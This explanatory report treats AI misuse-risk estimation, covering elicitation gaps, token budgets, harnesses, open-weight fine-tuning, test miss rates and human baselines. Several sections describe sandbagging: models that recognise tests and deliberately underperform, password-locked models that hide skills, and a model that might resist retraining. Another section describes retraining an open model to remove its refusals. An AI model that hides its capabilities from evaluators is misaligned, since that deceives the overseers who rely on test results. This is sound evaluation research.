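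Caban's broader point, that several moderate problems can add up to a serious one, is reasonable. But a single validity figure omits the direction of each error, which matters when estimating harm. Caban gives the airline-booking tasks a validity of 0.62 for their free passes and the web-browser tasks 0.72 for their broken checks. The first fault would raise an estimate of harm and the second would lower it, but the formula counts both as losses of validity.

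## How much more capability attackers can draw out than testers did

When testers prompt a model badly or stop it too early, its score is too low. The elicitation gap, g, is how much more capability attackers could draw from the model than its testers did, measured on the log-odds scale. If g is 1, a 5% success rate in the test becomes about 12.5% for the attacker, and 50% becomes about 73%.

For the strongest attackers, this error can only make test scores too low, so g is zero or more. If a model solves a task without cheating, a strong attacker could get the same result by copying the testers' setup. If it fails, the testers have learned only that their setup didn't work.

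The size of g depends on the attacker's skill and money. An amateur typing into a chat window gets less from a model than a state agency that can retrain it. After a model's release, g also grows as people publish better tools and computing gets cheaper. Attackers can improve on the testers' results by writing better prompts, using better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act repeatedly, also called a harness), using more computing for each task, training the model further, or combining several models.

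### The first estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on techniques that improve a model after training. To compare gains on different benchmarks, it converts each one into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique.

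Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, and having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions produced a gain above 26 on a mathematics benchmark. When a technique needed extra training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are only lower bounds. The gains were also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on instruction following but no gain on many other language benchmarks.

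To convert a compute-equivalent gain into a value of g, an analyst needs to know how quickly success on the relevant test rises with training compute. If tenfold more compute added 1 to the log-odds of success, a gain of 5 would correspond to a g of 0.7 and a gain of 20 to a g of 1.3. If it added only 0.5, both values of g would halve.

METR (2024) measured how further training and scaffolding changed GPT-4's success rate on 195 fairly easy tasks in programming, system administration and question answering. With the same simple scaffolding, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time, and the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and act as an assistant succeeded 30% of the time. Adding better prompts, more tools and a trained rater that picked the best of eight proposed actions raised the rate to 38%, but that increase was small enough to be due to chance. Two popular open-source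 agents did worse than METR's simplest one, so more elaborate scaffolding doesn't always help.

The experiment suggests that testers close most of the gap by testing a properly trained version of the model. METR was cautious about this conclusion, partly because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service. An attacker who had stolen the model might have achieved more.

### Larger budgets

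Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model can read and write during a task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports that tests with these limits missed some hacking ability. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Attempts at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so almost any criminal group could afford them.

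In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks (the length of task they could complete 80% of the time) rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, comparing a typical published compute budget for each benchmark with a larger one.

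| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

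The two large gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because typical budgets are already generous. AISI found a rise of about 25% on these two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The part of g that comes from compute therefore depends heavily on where the testers stopped. If testers publish success rates at several budgets, an analyst can see whether the rate was still rising at the limit and estimate what an attacker with a larger budget would get.

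On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. Feedback mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback within seconds, whereas someone growing a virus might wait days to learn that a step has failed.

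An attacker can also split a budget between several separate attempts and need only one to succeed. With ten attempts on the same total budget, the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. This gain shouldn't always be included in g, because a risk model that multiplies by the number of attempts may already account for it.

### Changing the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people needed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the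 model summarise the history instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found a bigger difference with GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory, though the model's reasoning setting differed between the two. At the maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

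Attackers don't need wealth or unusual skill to get a gain like this. At the maximum setting, the whole test cost about $17,000 with the better harness, compared with $26,000 with the standard one, and OpenAI offers the features to ordinary developers. ARC Prize reasonably uses a plain harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, but the resulting score can be a poor guide to the performance an attacker would get.

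METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such effect when it compared METR's own general-purpose agents with two commercial coding tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's agent in 50.7% of resampled datasets, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. Large harness gains seem most likely when the test setup lacks something the model was trained to use, and METR's agents probably lacked nothing of that kind.

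### Fine-tuning and combined models

Attackers can retrain a model if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before OpenAI released its weights. They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

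Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Its improvement on professional-level hacking exercises was within the margin of error, and none of the other methods tested added more than four points. The original model never refused these exercises, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon.

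According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model didn't reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field. OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release, but few outside groups could match this study's resources. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolding was simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

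Much smaller amounts of computing can matter too. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports a significant improvement on a set of hacking exercises from eight hours of computing on one high-end chip. The baseline was a basic agent that succeeded 58% of the time, and the improvement was clearest where each attempt started afresh. This doesn't contradict the results for gpt-oss, because a basic agent leaves more room for improvement than a model that its developer has already trained extensively.

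Wallace and colleagues mention that combining models could also bring gains, but they didn't test it. An attacker might use a safeguarded frontier model for the harmless-looking parts of a job and a weaker open model for the rest. Testing each model separately would miss what the pair can do, so this part of g has to rest mostly on judgement.

A model that always refuses has a success rate of 0%. The log-odds of 0% is minus infinity, so no finite g can raise the rate above 0%. It is better to measure g from a version of the model that doesn't refuse and to account for refusals in a separate factor for access, like the one SaferAI's researchers suggest.

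### Putting the gap into a likelihood

Let A be the log-odds of success that an attacker could reach on the test's tasks. The testers reached A − g. Since nobody knows g, the analyst considers a range of values and averages the likelihood over them, weighting each value by its probability:

p(s | A) = sum over g of p(g) × p(s | A − g)

Suppose a model solves 2 of 40 equally difficult tasks, and we want to compare the possibility that attackers could get a 5% success rate with the possibility that they could get 20%. Suppose also that g is 0 with probability 25%, 1 with 50%, and 2 with 25%.

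| Assumption about g | Chance of 2 out of 40 if attackers could reach 5% | Chance if attackers could reach 20% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| g is zero | 27.8% | 0.65% | 43 in favour of 5% |
| g is 0, 1 or 2 | 14.5% | 15.8% | 1.1 in favour of 20% |

If the testers drew out the model's full capability, their result is strong evidence for the lower figure. With realistic doubt about g, the same result barely distinguishes between the two figures. Adding more tasks wouldn't help much, because it would make the estimate of A − g more precise without separating A from g.

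An analyst can also start from the test result and add g. With the same three values, a success rate of 5% in the test becomes 5%, 12.5% or 28% for the attacker, and the average is 14.5%. Using the average g would give only 12.5%, because uncertainty about g raises the expected success rate, just as uncertainty about ability does. A Monte Carlo simulation should draw g once in each run and use it for every step that depends on the same ability. Weak testing would affect all those steps together, but drawing a new value for each step would let the errors partly cancel out.

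An analyst shouldn't add g to SaferAI's elicited mappings without changing the question the experts were asked, because some of them may already have allowed for weak testing in their answers.

### Choosing a distribution for g

The measured gains become easier to compare as shifts in log-odds.

| Change | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 | 5% | 30% | 2.1 |
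| METR's work on its GPT-4 agent | 30% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Larger budget, FrontierMath | about 51% | about 63% | 0.5 |
| Larger budget, Humanity's Last Exam | about 30% | about 42% | 0.5 |
| Harness settings, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 1.4 |
| Harness, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% | 3.7 |

The two budget rows are approximate because they subtract the average gain from the average score at the larger budget. The shifts for ARC-AGI-3 are only illustrative, because its score measures efficiency rather than the probability of success.

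These six shifts aren't a random sample, so an analyst should look for cases that resemble the test in question rather than use the average. If the testers used a well-trained version, a capable harness and a large budget, most of the probability for g might lie between 0 and 1, with a small chance of a much larger value. If they used a plain harness that discards the model's reasoning, a g above 1 would be unsurprising. The analyst also shouldn't simply add the shifts together, because a larger budget may be useless without a harness that retains earlier work, and two techniques may fix the same failures.

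Past gains may not predict future ones. Some techniques that Davidson and colleagues counted as enhancements, such as step-by-step reasoning, are now part of how developers train their models. Ordinary test scores already reflect these techniques, so attackers can't gain from them again. Newer models also benefit less from splitting a budget between separate attempts, according to McFadyen and colleagues.

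Larger budgets for a single attempt show the opposite trend. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, newer models generally gained more than older ones, and one recent model's time horizon for hacking tasks rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. This also violates the assumption in the likelihood calculation above that g has the same distribution for weak and strong models. An analyst who estimated g from older models would probably set it too low for a new one tested at a small budget.

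Published gains probably exaggerate what a typical change would achieve, since researchers are more likely to write up a technique that worked. But they can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet, which could be applied to an open model that may stay in use for years. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tries to predict such gains in compute-equivalent terms, but describes much of the work as guesswork. Widening the distribution for later years is easier to defend than assuming a particular rate of growth.

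### Safety margins

Many evaluators would rather not estimate a distribution. They can instead require safeguards before a model's score reaches the level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. METR's example evaluation protocol includes a margin because the developer might improve the model before the next round of tests, and outsiders might improve it too, especially if they steal the weights. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, testers should also measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of enhancement, which leaves less for the margin to cover.

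Using a margin amounts to choosing one high value of g. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when attackers can get it to complete half the tasks in a test. A margin of 1 would require safeguards once testers can get it to complete 27% of the tasks, and a margin of 2 would require them at 12%. Under the three-value distribution used earlier, there is a 25% chance that the true gap is larger than 1.

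Margins in percentage points are less consistent. A ten-point margin equals a g of 1.2 for a model that scores 5%, but only 0.4 for one that scores 50%. Like the capability thresholds it adjusts, a fixed margin doesn't estimate expected harm. But a company can state it before testing, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it.

### Attackers who get less than testers

Most criminals probably can't draw out as much capability as a professional evaluation team, which may have privileged access and months of practice with similar models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several language models did much better than novices without them, but the models working alone often did even better, so the novices apparently failed to draw out some of the models' ability.

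*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the laboratory trial that forecasters tried to predict. It likewise suggests that participants may have struggled to draw out the models' full capabilities, partly because novices can't easily recognise a wrong answer or tell what to ask next. It also raises the possibility that benchmarks overestimate how useful the models are to untrained people, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

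For such attackers, g can be negative. A risk model can give each type of attacker its own value, which helps because the average attacker can be a poor guide to the harm. Suppose an AI model succeeds 20% of the time in a test, and g is −1 for 95 of 100 criminal groups and +1 for the other five. The weaker groups would succeed 8% of the time and the stronger ones 40%, which averages 10%, half the test result. But if each success by a stronger group did twenty times as much damage as one by a weaker group, the five stronger groups would cause more than four fifths of the total damage.

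According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, testers can treat their own result as an upper limit only if they are at least as good at using the model as the attackers they stand in for, and stay ahead of them. Staying ahead is hardest to guarantee for open models, since better training methods or scaffolding could appear long after the test. A negative g may not last, because one skilled person can package a good harness or remove an open model's refusals, and thousands of less skilled people can then download the result.

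A benchmark gain also may not help in an attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably alert its owner. In AISI's hacking tests, too, the models learned whether they had succeeded and could keep trying without being caught. An analyst can include such gains in g and use the field shift t to correct for the tests' easier conditions, or leave the gains out of g and make no such correction in t. Removing them from g and then subtracting them again in t would understate the risk.

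## How often tests miss a capability that is there

An evaluation may miss a dangerous capability if attackers could get more out of the model than its testers did. In the earlier example, when the model failed the test, the estimated chance that it was capable fell from 20% to about 7% with a false-negative rate, or miss rate, of 30%, but only to 14% with a rate of 60%. An analyst who considers both rates equally likely can use their average, 45%, which gives an estimate of 10.6%.

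To measure a test's miss rate, testers need models that certainly have the capability, so that they can count how many fail. Nobody has an independent record of which models those are. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that it is hard to show that a model lacks a skill, because a better prompt might bring it out. The models that fail are therefore a mixture of models that lack the capability and models that have it but didn't show it on the test.

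A test also has no single miss rate. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place models on one scale of danger and use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. They assume that tests never exaggerate. If the tests' sensitivity is a constant r per unit of the scale, the chance of missing that a model has crossed a threshold is

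chance of a miss = e^(−r × distance past the threshold)

With an r of 0.5, the tests would miss a model one unit past the threshold 61% of the time and a model four units past it 14% of the time. Bova and colleagues use the formula to simulate testing programmes. They expect the real distribution of such estimates will usually be hard to measure.

### Two tests and two populations

Doctors have the same problem when no test for a disease is perfect. Walter and Irwig reported in 1988 that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard, a reference that is always right. Statisticians have developed ways to estimate a test's error rates without one.

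Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, give the same two tests to people in two populations, one with more disease than the other. Each person is positive on both tests, on only one of them, or on neither, which makes four possible results. The shares of people with each result add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent figures, and the two together supply six. There are also six unknowns: the share of people in each population who have the disease, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. If p is the share with the disease, then

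share positive on both = p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The left-hand product is the number of sick people both tests detect, and the right-hand product is the number of healthy people both tests wrongly flag. The other results have similar formulas. The equations have two solutions, one of which swaps the sick and the healthy. Analysts discard that one by assuming the tests do better than chance.

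Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases respectively. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well here.

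An AI version could use a hacking benchmark and a team of human experts as the two tests, with older and newer models as the two populations. It would need the three assumptions that *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists for the method. First, dangerous capabilities must be more common in one population than in the other, which is easy to arrange. Second, each test must have the same error rates in both populations, which is doubtful because newer models generally gain more from large computing budgets, so a test with a small budget would probably miss the capability more often in newer models. Third, the tests must be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a model is capable, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on the other.

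There are also too few AI models to estimate the miss rate precisely. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that, in a planned trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, the method would need about 50,000 samples to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points. Evaluators have at most a few hundred models. Even if they knew that 50 of these had the capability, an estimated miss rate of 30% would have a standard error of 6.5 points.

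### When tests miss for the same reason

Conditional independence is the assumption that can cause the largest errors when it is false. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are capable, and that each of two tests misses 40% of them but never flags an incapable model. If both tests miss the same 80 models, they agree on all 1,000, flagging 120 and clearing 880. Hui and Walter's method then gives an error rate of zero for both tests and estimates that only 12% of the models are capable, rather than 20%. Adding a second population wouldn't help, since the tests would agree perfectly there too.

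The table shows what the method estimates when the misses overlap completely, partly or only by chance.

| Correlation between the tests' misses | Estimated miss rate (truly 40%) | Estimated share capable (truly 20%) | Estimated chance that a model failing both tests is capable | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 15% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 12% | 0% | 9.1% |

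With a correlation of 0.5, a model that fails both tests is about nine times as likely to be capable as the analyst believes. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the test results, because the wrong estimates fit those results exactly.

Two AI evaluations may miss the same capable models because they use the same scaffolding, stop at the same token budget, or trigger the same refusals. Even very different tests can share misses if some cases are harder to detect than others. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* makes this point about mild and severe disease. Suppose half of the capable models are only just past the threshold, and each test misses 70% of those and 10% of the rest. Each test then misses 40% of capable models overall. But 25% of capable models are missed by both tests, rather than the 16% that independence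 would imply, and the method estimates each test's miss rate as 25% instead of 40%.

A more extreme case would be a model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Every test the model recognised would miss the capability, however different those tests looked to their designers. Another benchmark would help only if the model didn't recognise it or couldn't hide its skill there. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, write that frontier models already have many of the abilities sandbagging would require, including the ability to behave differently during an evaluation.

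It is sometimes reasonable to assume that different tests make errors independently. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of correlated errors among several ways of testing for a genetic variant. AI evaluations probably have the best chance of independent errors if separate teams run them with different tools and at least one evaluation involves retraining the model.

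### More tests, and ranges instead of estimates

Extra tests can provide enough data to estimate some of the overlap in the tests' errors. Three tests in one population give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. Four tests give fifteen frequencies for nine unknowns, six more than needed. Statisticians call this a latent class model because nobody observes which class, capable or incapable, each model belongs to. But four tests form six pairs, and each pair could share errors among capable models, among incapable ones, or among both. That makes twelve possible overlaps and only six extra frequencies, so analysts still have to decide which overlaps to include.

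Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients and five tests, four of which tended to miss the same sick people. An analysis that ignored this overlap gave 95% intervals that contained the true sensitivity of those four tests only about 80% of the time. For the fifth, independent test, the 95% intervals for its specificity contained the true value in only 8% of simulations. The analysis underestimated this specificity because it tends to count a case as a false alarm when the independent test detects it and the other four miss it.

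An elicitation method could look unreliable because it finds capabilities that the standard evaluations miss. Evaluators can partly guard against this mistake by checking whether an exploit really works.

Allowing for the overlap fixed the problem in the simulation, but analysts of real data don't know where the overlap is. Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed results from 320 patients with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The estimated miss rate of the culture test was 40% when they allowed the blood tests to share errors among infected people, 26% when they allowed it among uninfected people, and 33% when they allowed it among both. The three versions predicted the data about equally well. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that the usual checks of fit don't reliably identify which tests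 share errors. They tried allowing every pair of tests to share errors and using priors that pull small overlaps towards zero. This worked reasonably well when the overlap was only among the sick, but the calculation often failed to converge when the pattern was more complex.

An analyst who doesn't want to guess how much two tests' misses overlap can calculate a range for the miss rate instead. Suppose a thorough evaluation misses 20% of capable models and never flags an incapable one. It flags 160 of 1,000 models, so 200 must be capable, and 40 of those are among the 840 it didn't flag. A cheaper test flags 120 of the 160, plus 50 of the 840. Those 50 might include all of the 40 missed models or none of them. The cheaper test therefore detects between 120 and 160 of the 200 capable models, so its miss rate is between 20% and 40%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference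 Tests* (2022) derives bounds like these and applies them to COVID-19 antigen tests. Calculating the range still requires the thorough evaluation's miss rate, which nobody knows for AI.

### Models with a planted skill

Researchers can create known positives by training a model to hide a skill it has. Greenblatt and colleagues made password-locked models, which answer as well as they can when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The answers given with the password show that the skill is there. The researchers then try to recover the skill without the password, and any skill they fail to recover is a miss.

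Ordinary prompts show only the locked model's weaker performance, but retraining worked well at recovering the hidden performance. On tasks that needed long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a mediocre model recovered only part of the hidden performance, however many the researchers used. Rewarding correct answers without giving any demonstrations recovered most of the hidden coding skill but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. The hardest skills to recover by retraining may therefore be those that exceed what human experts can demonstrate.

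Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, turned the idea into a contest. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. An auditing team had 160 person-hours to identify the two that hid skills, without retraining any of the models. It flagged one but missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest models, so it classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain, it caught the model it had missed and cleared one honest model, but it also cleared the skill-hiding model it had previously flagged, leaving two of the five classified correctly.

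Each time, the auditors missed one of the two models that were hiding a capability, but one miss in two is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models, five of them from a practice round, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

Recovering the skill was easier than working out which models had hidden it. Training on one correct demonstration of the task brought out the full hidden performance of both models. The auditors ran out of time before training one of the models this way, so the researchers did it after the contest. That model hid its skill on a single set of hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks did not reveal the skill. Training on the demonstration raised its score on those exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training probably also taught the model something new.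 Some honest models improved too, which makes it harder for an auditor to tell which models are hiding something. This matters less for a harm estimate, because testers can retrain every model and use the higher score.

The contest represents a developer who trains a model to fool its testers. Greenblatt and colleagues instead used their models to study skills that testers can't find a prompt for. Both experiments are less informative about ordinary misses from poor tools or small budgets, since entering a password doesn't show what a model could do with better software. Planted skills may also be unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had learned to hide skills from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned to do so afterwards. A model that hid skills in pursuit of its own goals might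 also resist retraining in ways that password-locked models don't. On the other hand, the team in the contest was trying to defeat the auditors, which most developers presumably don't do. A miss rate from planted skills could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary models.

### Later tests and discoveries in use

A later test with better tools or a larger budget can be used to estimate how much an earlier one missed. Larger token budgets raised models' average score on Humanity's Last Exam from about 30% to 42%. If the models could still answer everything they had answered before, the test with the smaller budget missed 12 of every 42 questions they were able to answer, or about 29%. That is the miss rate for single questions. The miss rate for a capability threshold depends on how many models cross the threshold when the test improves, and it could be zero if every model is far from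 it.

Re-tests give only a minimum for the miss rate, because they can also miss the capability. Suppose an evaluation finds a capability in 12 models, and a re-test finds it in the same 12 and three more. The first evaluation missed at least 3 of 15, or 20%. If both tests missed the capability in another five models, the first evaluation missed 8 of 20, or 40%. The observed rate also may not apply to models that weren't re-tested, because evaluators have most reason to re-test leading models and those they already suspect.

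Looking at capabilities that people first discover while using a model avoids some of the testers' blind spots. But Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few natural cases in which testers had failed to bring out a skill, such as some models answering worse when users described themselves as uneducated, so they made artificial ones. Users are most likely to notice skills that are useful and easy to trigger, in models that many people use, and a criminal who discovers a dangerous skill has good reason to keep it secret.

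Each discovery can prove that a test missed a capability, but not how many other misses remain. Drug companies have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to judge how common a side effect is.

### When testers have found no misses

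Suppose that testers collect n known positives and their evaluation detects all of them. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that still gives it a 5% chance is the upper 95% limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for the upper limit on a side effect's rate when no patient in a trial has it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends an approximation, the rule of three, for samples larger than 30. If a test catches all of 60 known positives, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 5%. With only the two capability-hiding models that Taylor and colleagues unlocked by retraining, the exact limit is 78%.

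In the example with a prior of 20%, a failed test would lower the estimate to 1.3% if the miss rate were 5%, but only to 17% if it were 78%. These are cautious figures rather than best guesses. An analyst who had considered every miss rate equally likely would expect a rate of 25% after two detections and no misses. A failed test would then lower the estimate to 6.2%. With so few cases, that estimate depends heavily on what the analyst believed about the miss rate beforehand.

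Here n is the number of independent cases. Hiding the same skill in sixty copies of one model wouldn't give an n of 60, because a method that unlocks one copy will probably unlock the others. Both hiders in the contest came from the same Llama model, so even an n of 2 may be too high. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, testers would need at least 59 known positives with no misses, from different developers and with skills that stayed hidden for different reasons.

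## Using human performance as the common scale

Many evaluators give people the same test as the model to relate a score such as θ to what the model can do in practice. If the model scores about as well as a group of people who can do a task in the real world, it seems to follow that the model can do that task too, or that someone with its help can.

This inference has two links that can fail separately. Let M mean that the model is at least as good as H at the skill under test. Then

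p(X | score) = p(M | score) × p(X | M) + p(not M | score) × p(X | not M)

Suppose a model scores as well as professional virologists, and X is a novice growing a virus in a laboratory with the model's help. An analyst might think there is a 60% chance that the model is as skilled as the virologists (M), and that the novice would succeed 50% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it isn't. The probability of X is then (60% × 50%) + (40% × 5%), or 32%. Someone who concludes from an "expert level" score that the novice can now do an expert's work is treating both p(M | score) and p(X | M) as 100%.

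Comparing how people and models answer individual questions helps an analyst estimate p(M | score). To estimate p(X | M), researchers have to watch the model, or people using it, attempt something like X.

### How evaluators collect the human figures

Hacking and software tests usually measure human performance by how long people take to complete a task. Cybench uses the fastest teams' times, and METR uses the times of skilled professionals. Biology tests usually compare the share of questions that humans and models answer correctly.

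The best-known of these is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. PhD-level virologists developed its 322 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. In 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

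Models outscored experts even earlier on tests of textbook knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on a test of concepts relevant to weapons, while experts scored 60%. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models were mostly below expert baselines on public multiple-choice tests of this kind in early 2023, but soon clearly exceeded them.

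Another scale ranks attackers instead of test-takers. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, defined five levels of operational capacity for a study of who might steal a model's weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises these levels.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs |
| OC2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
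| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Leading cyber institutions in their standard operations |
| OC5 | The top cyber institutions on their highest priorities |

OC2, for example, covers one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. The OC levels describe attackers' skills and resources but don't include test scores. An evaluator couldn't say that a model performs at OC3 until people with the skills and resources of an OC3 group had taken the same test.

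### Which people, and how hard they tried

The fastest team's time tends to fall as more teams take part. Suppose half of all teams would solve a task within four hours, and a team one standard deviation faster would need about an hour and a half. The fastest of ten such teams would typically take about 50 minutes, and the fastest of a hundred about 20. A model that solved the task would get credit for 20 or 50 minutes of human work, although the median team would need four hours. Timed baselines have a similar problem if analysts average only successful attempts, because the people who gave up would probably have taken longest.

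Low effort, by contrast, makes the model look more capable, because experts who are tired or badly paid for their time work more slowly and answer fewer questions correctly. A baseline of students or general biologists would have the same effect if the analyst described them as virologists.

Small panels make the label "human-level" unreliable. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench has 99 questions about real biological data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Anthropic classed 76 as human-solvable because at least one of up to five experts answered correctly. If each expert had a 20% chance of answering a question, all five would fail about a third of the time, and the question would count as unsolvable by humans. The label also describes the best person on the panel rather than a typical one.

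In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT and beat every expert who had taken it. About three dozen experts had taken the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Under the formula for tests with no observed misses, if none of 36 experts outscores a model, up to 8% of similar experts still might. Individual scores are also noisy because experts often answer only some of the questions. On another SecureBio test, the only expert the model did not outscore had answered just two questions in their own field.

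A model's score may also cover only part of a test. SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores, for example, leave out any question the model refused. On a related test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. That score can't be compared directly with an expert's, because the questions a model refuses may be harder or easier than the ones it answers.

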